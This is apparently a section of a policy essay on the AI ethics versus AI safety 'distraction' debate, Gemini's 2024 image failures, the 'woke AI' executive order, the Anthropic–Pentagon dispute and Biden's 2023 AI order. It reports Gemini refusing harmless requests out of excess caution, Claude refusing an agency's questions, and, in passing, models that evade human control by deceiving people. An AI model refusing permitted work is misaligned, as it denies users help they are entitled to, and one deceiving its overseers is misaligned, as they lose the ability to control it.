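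Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a "false binary". Researchers disagree about many questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Their answers do not divide them neatly into two groups. A person may expect very capable AI within a few years and also consider biased policing urgent. Neither stereotype fits groups such as open-source developers, security professionals, people outside the rich countries, and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster. The two supposed camps also agree on much, including that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously and that regulation is necessary.

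Two studies of research papers, one by Roytburg and Miller and one by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, give this view some support, since many researchers use the vocabulary of both fields and few papers openly confront the other field. But neither study covered social media, where many of the harshest remarks of 2023 appeared.

A false picture can still affect how people behave. Bristow and colleagues draw on research about ideological sorting, in which opinions on separate questions line up into mutually exclusive groups. In a sorted debate, few people agree with one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Such people are valuable because they can vouch for an idea to an audience that would reject it from an opponent. Without them, each group knows the other mainly by its stereotype. Bristow and colleagues feared that political parties would then adopt the existing sides, as had happened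 with climate change and Covid-19, and that regulation would stall. They advised researchers to say publicly when they agreed with the other side and to test disputed claims where they could, including the claim that the two concerns compete for attention and resources.

### The argument at its strongest

Critics usually put the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, a strong version runs as follows:

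1. The public, journalists, funders and lawmakers can deal with only a few AI problems at a time.
2. Warnings of extinction take up some of this capacity, and much of it would otherwise have gone to present-day harms.
3. Present-day harms are certain, and many of their victims have little power to make themselves heard, whereas extinction by AI is speculative.
4. AI companies benefit when discussion moves from their existing products to future ones, and they have the means to keep it there.
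5. Therefore, warnings of extinction leave identifiable people worse off for the sake of a danger that may not exist, and the problem will not correct itself.

The third premise depends on the size of the risk, which is itself disputed. If the chance of losing control of AI is one in ten, moving some attention to it is reasonable even if other work suffers, but even a small diversion is a waste if the chance is negligible. Two people could therefore accept the same data on where attention goes and still disagree about whether to call it distraction.

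The second premise is a factual claim, and it may be false even though attention is limited. Attention to extinction could come from subjects unrelated to AI, and it could also lead people to notice AI's other problems. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) expect the two concerns to reinforce each other. They argue that fear of catastrophe can win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy, and that rules against present-day harms give lawmakers something to amend when AI becomes more capable. They also think a political culture that recognizes one AI risk will more readily recognize another. They do not test this, and the opposite is also possible, since people who resent one kind of AI regulation may resent the next.

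Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, examined a different version of the argument. In this version, talk of existential risk has four effects that together distract from present-day harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They found little evidence that the talk had caused any of these. For instance, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, even though they played risks down.

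These objections succeed against the claim that warnings of extinction *gave* companies their power. They are weaker against the more modest fourth premise above, that powerful companies can make use of the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless.

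The second premise also combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present-day harms. The second is that money and talent will move from one field to the other. The third concerns who gets to define the problem, meaning whose experts officials consult and whose questions they treat as important.

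### Experiments on public concern

The largest test concerns public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group in each study read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, all participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

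As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The figure in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

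| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only one clearly different from zero is a small increase. The one negative estimate is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, which just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 after the adjustment. The third study, which was larger, did not find this drop. Its published figures imply a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any drop among its participants was probably very small. However, all of those participants were American, while half of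 the second study's were British, so the third study does not rule out an effect in Britain.

Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact. People who heard about extinction thus became more worried about it without becoming less worried about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

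The design leaves part of the claim about public attention untested. A participant can give every danger a high score, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The first two studies included some measures closer to a real choice, such as ranking the outcomes and signing a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also saw five headlines once, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect. To keep the tone and political slant constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. This made the comparison fair but removed much of what had angered people in 2023, when the warnings came from Musk and the heads of AI companies.

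An informal survey of 82 people, done as a project for a course on AI safety, instead varied whether respondents answered questions about AI safety or AI bias first. Those who began with safety did not rate bias as less important, and they supported policy against it more strongly (a coefficient of 0.23). Concern about safety was also modestly correlated with concern about bias (0.28). The increase in policy support is weak evidence, because the survey compared three measures in both directions. With six independent comparisons, the chance of at least one "significant" result by luck is about one in four. At most, the results are consistent with those of Hoes and Gilardi, who also found no sign that attention to AI safety reduces concern about present harms.

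Internet searches give a rough idea of what people do outside a survey. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Google search data from the months around the two statements. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in AI and copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear change. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards AI safety, called this weak evidence because something else in the news could have affected several of the searches at once. The fall in copyright searches is a reason not to treat all present-day harms alike.

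No one appears to have directly replicated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. In the closest later work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They report that concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or campaign organizations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, extinction does not compete well with other issues for public concern, which makes the first claim even less plausible.

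### Money and the choice of problems

The evidence on funding is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding after the statements. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also increased its yearly funding for DAIR. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present-day harms. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show how much the field would have received without the warnings of extinction. Foundations also often decide on grants many months ahead.

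The evidence on whether AI safety has drawn talent away from AI ethics is mostly testimony. Bristow and colleagues report a belief among people in AI ethics that AI safety has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential posts, and that some in AI safety dispute the supposed imbalance in resources. A fair test would have to find out what the recruits would otherwise have done, because AI ethics lost only those who would have studied subjects such as algorithmic bias, not those who would have gone into finance.

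The third claim was closest to what Gebru and her co-authors wanted. They said that immigrants facing automated border controls, artists, gig workers and the people who filter chatbots' outputs "should have a say", and they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to decide for them. Officials could consult none of these people without changing the public opinion that Hoes and Gilardi measured.

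The evidence from 2023 for the charge of distraction is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues find this natural because international meetings deal with global dangers, just as climate summits give warming priority over habitat loss. That may explain the choice of subjects, but the choice still determined which experts were useful to the organizers. In the US Congress, by contrast, members of both parties introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Some members of the European Parliament wrote their own version of the pause letter, although they doubted its warnings of extinction. Their letter may have helped to speed up the EU's AI Act, which deals largely with present-day harms.

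*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the charge of distraction as contested. It cites the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas leave out documented harms. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Researchers could study much of this from public records by comparing who testified before legislatures and advised ministries before and after the spring of 2023, and which harms they discussed.

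## Google's image generator and the charge of "woke AI"

Critics of the 2023 letters wanted more attention given to discrimination, unpaid artists and badly paid data workers. Many American conservatives complain instead that chatbots lean left, image tools treat white people worse than others, and safeguards amount to censorship. These are present-day harms too, since a named company makes the product and identifiable users feel insulted or silenced by it. The best-known example came from Google in February 2024.

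### What happened at Google

At the start of that month, Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Users soon posted pictures in which America's Founding Fathers were Black, the pope was a woman and a German soldier of the Nazi era had dark skin. Gemini also often failed to produce images of white people when users asked for them. Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias, and the company stopped Gemini from generating images of people. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees that the tool had "shown bias" and that this was completely unacceptable. Gemini's text answers also drew criticism. Elon Musk shared a screenshot of one that described it as hard to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

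Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. It had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, such as historical scenes. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group or to get history wrong.

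The tuning was a remedy for a harm that AI ethics researchers had documented. Many of the image collections used to train such tools contain mostly white people or show most doctors as men, and the tools repeat these patterns.

People explained the failure in different ways. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* mentions critics who blamed a pro-diversity bias in Google's culture and others who saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong. Someone in AI safety could see a small case of a developer failing to get the behaviour it intended, while a critic of the industry could blame haste. Axios' June 2024 article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* notes that retraining a large model is expensive and takes months, so companies in a hurry to sell their products patched them instead.

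These explanations are compatible. Google chose to show a range of people when a request doesn't specify whom to show, and a user can reasonably object to that choice. But it had no reason to want images of Black Founding Fathers, which embarrassed the company. Google's account is weakest on the refusals. Excessive caution explains why Gemini refused harmless requests, but not why it so often refused requests for images of white people. The tuning probably made the model treat those requests differently from others, and Raghavan did not explain how.

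### How "safety" came to mean limits on speech

Axios traces how "AI safety" came to mean several things in about ten years. Researchers first used it for the danger that an advanced system would develop aims hostile to humanity. Then police, lenders and employers began to use AI, and ethics specialists warned of programs that could deny people a loan or their freedom because of their skin colour. After the release of ChatGPT, companies also had to stop chatbots from repeating hate speech and falsehoods about vaccines, so they added "guardrails", or limits on what a model will produce. The public knows the guardrails best, because anyone who uses a chatbot may have a request refused, while companies test for loss of control internally.

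Many on the right took results like Gemini's, which guardrails had produced, as proof that the large companies' AI was "woke", a term conservatives use for left-wing views on race and gender that they consider dogmatic. Axios credits Musk with leading an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of guardrails against racism, antisemitism and other offensive speech. This definition makes sense to people who think censorship is more dangerous than hate speech. Axios adds that Musk has himself restricted users of his social network, X, who criticized him or his companies.

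Given this history, hostility could carry over through a shared word, since a conservative may hear "AI safety" and think of censorship. But Axios describes how prominent people used the term and does not measure how audiences reacted to it. Musk is a counterexample, because he despised the guardrails but had also signed the 2023 letter that warned of losing control of civilization.

### Musk's argument and its steps

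Musk has connected the two concerns directly. In May 2024 he told an audience at the Milken Institute, a think tank, that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect. He argues more broadly that a model trained to put political aims above truth could become dangerous once it is powerful and widely used. His argument is a right-coded counterpart to Brauner and Chan's attempt to show that present-day harms and extinction risk have common causes.

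For Musk's argument to work, developers must be training models to serve a political aim even where it conflicts with the truth. Second, the training must give the model a general priority, not just produce a few strange answers. Third, that priority must survive as the model becomes more capable and people let it act on its own. Fourth, a capable system with that priority would have to sacrifice nearly everything else to it. The last two steps come from a well-known AI safety thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible destroys civilization in the process. Musk in effect replaces the paper clips with a political goal such as diversity.

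The Gemini case partly supports the claim about training. Google tuned the model for diversity, and accuracy suffered. "Taught to lie" suggests that Google wanted the false pictures, which Raghavan denied. But the argument does not depend on intent, since an aim that accidentally overrides accuracy could be just as harmful.

These incidents give much less support to the claim that training creates a general priority. An image of a Black Founding Father shows that Google's engineers applied a rule too widely, not that the model preferred diversity to truth in everything it did. Gemini's answer about Stalin also changed after people complained, so at least some of the faults were easy to correct, although engineers can correct an answer without removing what produced it. Another common example is a chatbot's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone (refer to them as the wrong gender)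 even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This ranking of values is absurd, but a chatbot's answer to an imaginary dilemma is weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled anything important.

Musk's version of the argument is unlikely to persuade people who think uncontrollable AI is impossible, because they will reject the remaining steps, as they do in every other version. It may be more persuasive to conservatives who already distrust Google, because it gives them a reason to care how developers set a model's aims.

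The argument does not depend on the political aim being left-wing. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, mentions Gemini's images of female popes alongside an episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Musk's own company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". If an aim is dangerous because it might override everything else, an aim that Musk likes is dangerous too. Truthfulness is also not enough to make a model safe. Axios' list of dangers includes accurate instructions for making biological weapons, and a system could know every relevant fact and still pursue a terrible goal.

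Apart from its politics, Musk's argument is that developers cannot reliably give a model the aims they intend. Brauner and Chan had drawn the same lesson from a program that discriminated against Black patients. The two examples appeal to different audiences, and a person who finds one convincing may dismiss the other as propaganda.

### The order of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order cites the pictures of the pope and the Founding Fathers, without naming Google, and the answer about the nuclear apocalypse. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat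 to reliable AI". This uses the language of extinction for a complaint about accuracy, and the order does not require suppliers to guard against loss of control.

The order applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Suppliers must develop them according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
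- Ideological neutrality: developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

New contracts must include these terms. If a supplier breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the system.

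These duties are milder than the title suggests. A supplier can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments built into its model, for example by showing the agency the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The order allows exceptions for national security systems and expresses reluctance to regulate what companies sell to private customers. But a company that offers everyone the same model might still change it for all its customers to keep its federal contracts.

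Critics object that the order imposes a viewpoint while claiming to forbid one. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since it surely could not mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The order's wording strengthens the objection, because DEI is the only dogma it names and its definitions count the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Scholars study both concepts, so a supplier whose model accurately summarizes their work could satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still worry about breaking the neutrality principle.

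The order's defenders can reply that a customer may set terms for what it buys, and that the ban on partisan judgments covers right-wing ones too. A Stanford HAI brief gives each side some support. It argues that true political neutrality is impossible, because even a moderate opinion is a political position, but that developers can approximate it. On that view, developers could meet a requirement to disclose their political choices but not a requirement to have no politics. The order contains some of each, so its effect depends on how officials enforce it.

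### The label reaches Anthropic

Anthropic was an unlikely company to call woke, because it was known mainly for warning about catastrophic risks. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused it of stirring up fear to get regulation that would suit it, and of trying to bring in woke AI through Democratic states. Anthropic rejected the accusation. Sacks had put laws against catastrophe and laws against bias under one label, which gave conservatives who disliked the bias laws a reason to distrust the catastrophe laws too.

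Four months later Anthropic was in open conflict with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024 and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He said current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but he did not oppose such weapons in principle.

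Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department said it did not intend to use AI in either way, and that a supplier should have no say in the matter. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, said that federal law and the department's own policies already prohibited both uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supported part of this view. He said that contractors do not usually tell the department how to use their products, because it would then have to negotiate every use. He also noted that AI was new and largely untested.

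The department threatened both to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and to declare the company a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as essential to national security and the second as a danger. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* quotes his post, which called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and issued it formally on 3 March. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

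Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports her finding that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government. The department could still stop using Claude by lawful means.

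On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk more broadly, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority found that the department reasonably feared lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

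| | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No (the dissenting judge disagreed) |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

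Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

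### What "woke" meant in the dispute

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions concerned race, gender or censorship. Amodei noted that members of Congress from both parties had opposed the government's purchases of personal data. Trump was therefore applying "woke" to something well outside the subject of his order of the previous July.

OpenAI's treatment suggests that the "woke" label had more to do with the quarrel with Anthropic than with the content of Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the ban that he shared Anthropic's limits, and within hours of the ban OpenAI had its own agreement with the department. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons.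 The comparison is imperfect, because the two companies' terms may differ in detail and OpenAI had not publicly defied a deadline.

There is also little sign that the charge of wokeness caused the break. The department continued to use Claude on classified networks after the July order and Sacks's criticism. It kept seeking work with Anthropic even after the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes a passage in which Judge Lin considered this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The two courts disagreed about whether the government was punishing a critic or responding to the refusal of a contract term, but neither motive depends on an opinion about biased algorithms. The label may have made the ban easier to defend to Trump's supporters, which would be a smaller effect than causing the break.

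In November a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's warnings about long-term risks against it. The think tank urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and pointed to the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Government lawyers had argued similarly in California that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot inspect them as it would inspect hardware. People in AI safety have long worried about this opacity and usually see it as a reason for more safeguards, but the government used it to justify excluding a supplier that insisted on safeguards.

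Seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties asked the court to reconsider. In their filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they called the designation politically motivated and warned that companies could not keep promises to develop AI safely if the department might blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked. That pressure would apply to both limits on surveillance and precautions against loss of control, even if nobody in government objected to either on ideological grounds.

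## The US executive order of 2023 and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have, and the next president can revoke it without asking Congress. Order 14110 covered both biased tenant screening and AI-assisted biological weapons, which makes it the clearest American case of bundling.

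### What the order required

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) deals with the most capable models. In it, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deceiving people. People in AI safety worry most about the last of these.

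Companies had to tell the government which of these models they were training or planned to train, who held the finished models, and how they protected them from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Biden asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help someone obtain a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

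The duty applied at first to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. The Commerce Department could change all these figures.

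These duties bound private companies because Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, which the Defense Department later threatened to use against Anthropic. He also invoked emergency economic powers to make American cloud-computing firms report foreign customers who trained large models, although the Commerce Department first had to propose regulations. The reporting duty did not let officials forbid anything, so a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model.

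Sections 6, 7 and 8, on workers, civil rights and consumers, cover more subjects but use weaker measures. Biden asked the Labor Department for best practices on job loss and the monitoring of employees, and asked other agencies only to consider encouraging employers to adopt them. The Justice Department had to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil-rights law and report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. Federal contractors would get guidance on discrimination by hiring software, and landlords on software that screens tenants. Biden "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias.

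The strongest provision against present-day harms applied to the government's own use of AI. Biden told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, an agency would have to look for disparate impacts and reduce them, tell people it was using AI, and let them appeal to a human.

The main new burden on AI companies therefore came from the section on dangerous capabilities, while the sections on equity contained most of the language that conservatives dislike. In one of them, Biden promised to protect people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". But guidance could still lead to binding rules. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had produced a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI, although Biden had told the health department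 only to consider such steps.

### Why Biden joined the two concerns

In a single sentence in the order's opening sections, Biden listed discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and risks to national security as possible results of irresponsible AI use. He wanted a coordinated approach across the whole government, and much of that approach depended on testing. Section 2 called for evaluations to check that systems worked as intended, resisted misuse and complied with federal law, which would cover a hiring program as well as a model that can provide information about pathogens. The definition of red-teaming included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers look for. A company's report on a frontier model could therefore include findings about both racial bias and weapons.

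Biden also argued that Americans could trust AI to advance civil rights only if its developers and users had to meet standards against discrimination and abuse. Neither reason required a single document, however. He could have signed one order on frontier models and another on civil rights, and cited the same testing guidelines in both.

Both communities got part of what they had asked for that spring. People in AI safety got mandatory reports and official tests for biological and cyber dangers, but not the pause or the liability for harm that the Future of Life Institute's letter had demanded. The order did not impose the duties of disclosure and responsibility that Gebru and her co-authors had wanted, and companies reported to officials, not the public. But it covered housing, public benefits, policing and workplace surveillance, which the institute's letter had left out. Both sides had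 wanted watermarks, and Biden asked for a report on them, followed by guidance.

Someone in AI ethics could thus complain that Biden had used legal requirements to address future dangers but advice to address existing ones. For someone in AI safety, the complaint could be that reports are of limited use to officials who cannot act on them. Both would still lose something if the order was repealed, and TIME reported that the Republican promise to scrap it worried some AI experts.

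### From the party platform to the Action Plan

Trump began to signal that he would repeal the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party (2024) promised the repeal in its platform of 8 July, calling the order "dangerous" and objecting that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The first objection fits the reporting duty and the second fits the equity provisions, although the platform names neither. According to the Washington Examiner, critics made the first kind of objection more fully, complaining that the order was too stringent and could make the United States lose its lead over China.

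Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in its *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden's use of unilateral authority in a 110-page order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing support in both parties for legislation. The institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes him opposing AI laws made "by executive decree". If he is right, an order on frontier models alone would also have provoked Republicans.

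Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 documents for revocation, and the AI order is the 59th. In the introduction, Trump complains about DEI, open borders and climate policy. Biden's order touched on all three, since it also eased visas for AI specialists and asked the Energy Department to develop AI tools against climate change. But the introduction does not mention AI or reports on dangerous models. To carry out the revocations, Trump told agencies to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology".

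The same list includes two earlier Biden orders, on racial equity and on policing, which the AI order's civil-rights sections had cited as part of their basis. The reporting duty was based on an act of Congress, which Trump could not revoke, but the duty lapsed with the order that had used the act to impose it.

Later that week Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he combined the platform's two objections, calling for AI free from "engineered social agendas" and describing the policies he was revoking as barriers to innovation. He told his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to change or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda. Fortune (2025) linked the order's language to Musk's complaints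 about "woke AI". It also quoted the director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, who said that agencies had already frozen work begun under Biden.

The replacement order called for an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, the day of Trump's order on "woke AI". The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, states that Biden's order was repealed because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan mentions DEI separately, where it instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

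The framework is voluntary guidance that helps organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. It predates Biden's order, which told NIST to write a companion for generative AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) advises that organizations relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against the deleted risks. NIST itself continued to use the framework. Its December 2025 draft guide to AI and cybersecurity builds on it, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

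### What Trump dropped, kept and rebuilt

The table compares the main provisions of Biden's order with Trump's policy up to the summer of 2026.

| Provision of 2023 | Legal force | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and clusters | Binding on companies | Dropped; voluntary early access to models from June 2026 |
| Guidelines and tools for testing models | Guidance and government research | Kept, with more emphasis on national security |
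| Precautions against AI-assisted biological weapons | Studies, and a condition of federal research money | Biosecurity kept as a priority |
| Risk practices for agencies' own AI | Binding on agencies | Revised; council of chief AI officers kept |
| Measures against discrimination in hiring, housing, benefits and policing | Mostly guidance on existing law | Dropped |
| Studies of job loss | Reports to the president | Rebuilt, with money for retraining |
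| Best practices on the monitoring of workers | Guidance | Dropped |
| Consumer protection | Encouragement to regulators | Partly reversed; review of Federal Trade Commission cases begun under Biden |

Much of the research on dangerous models survived. The Action Plan calls for research on interpretability (understanding why models give the answers they do), control and robustness, and for more testing by NIST and its renamed AI institute. Its stated reason is that the military will find it hard to use systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. People in AI safety want the same research because they fear losing control of AI. This is close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had recommended, in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

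The administration removed racial equity from its AI policy much more thoroughly than it removed present-day harms in general. The plan sets up a research hub to study AI's effects on workers and supports retraining for people who lose their jobs, but its chapter on workers leaves out unions and workplace monitoring. Bias remained a concern in a form associated with the political right, since NIST's institute has to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Some older work on bias may also continue. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists one task group on bias and limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security.

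Nothing replaced the reporting duty until 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials. Under the new order, companies may let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark for which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

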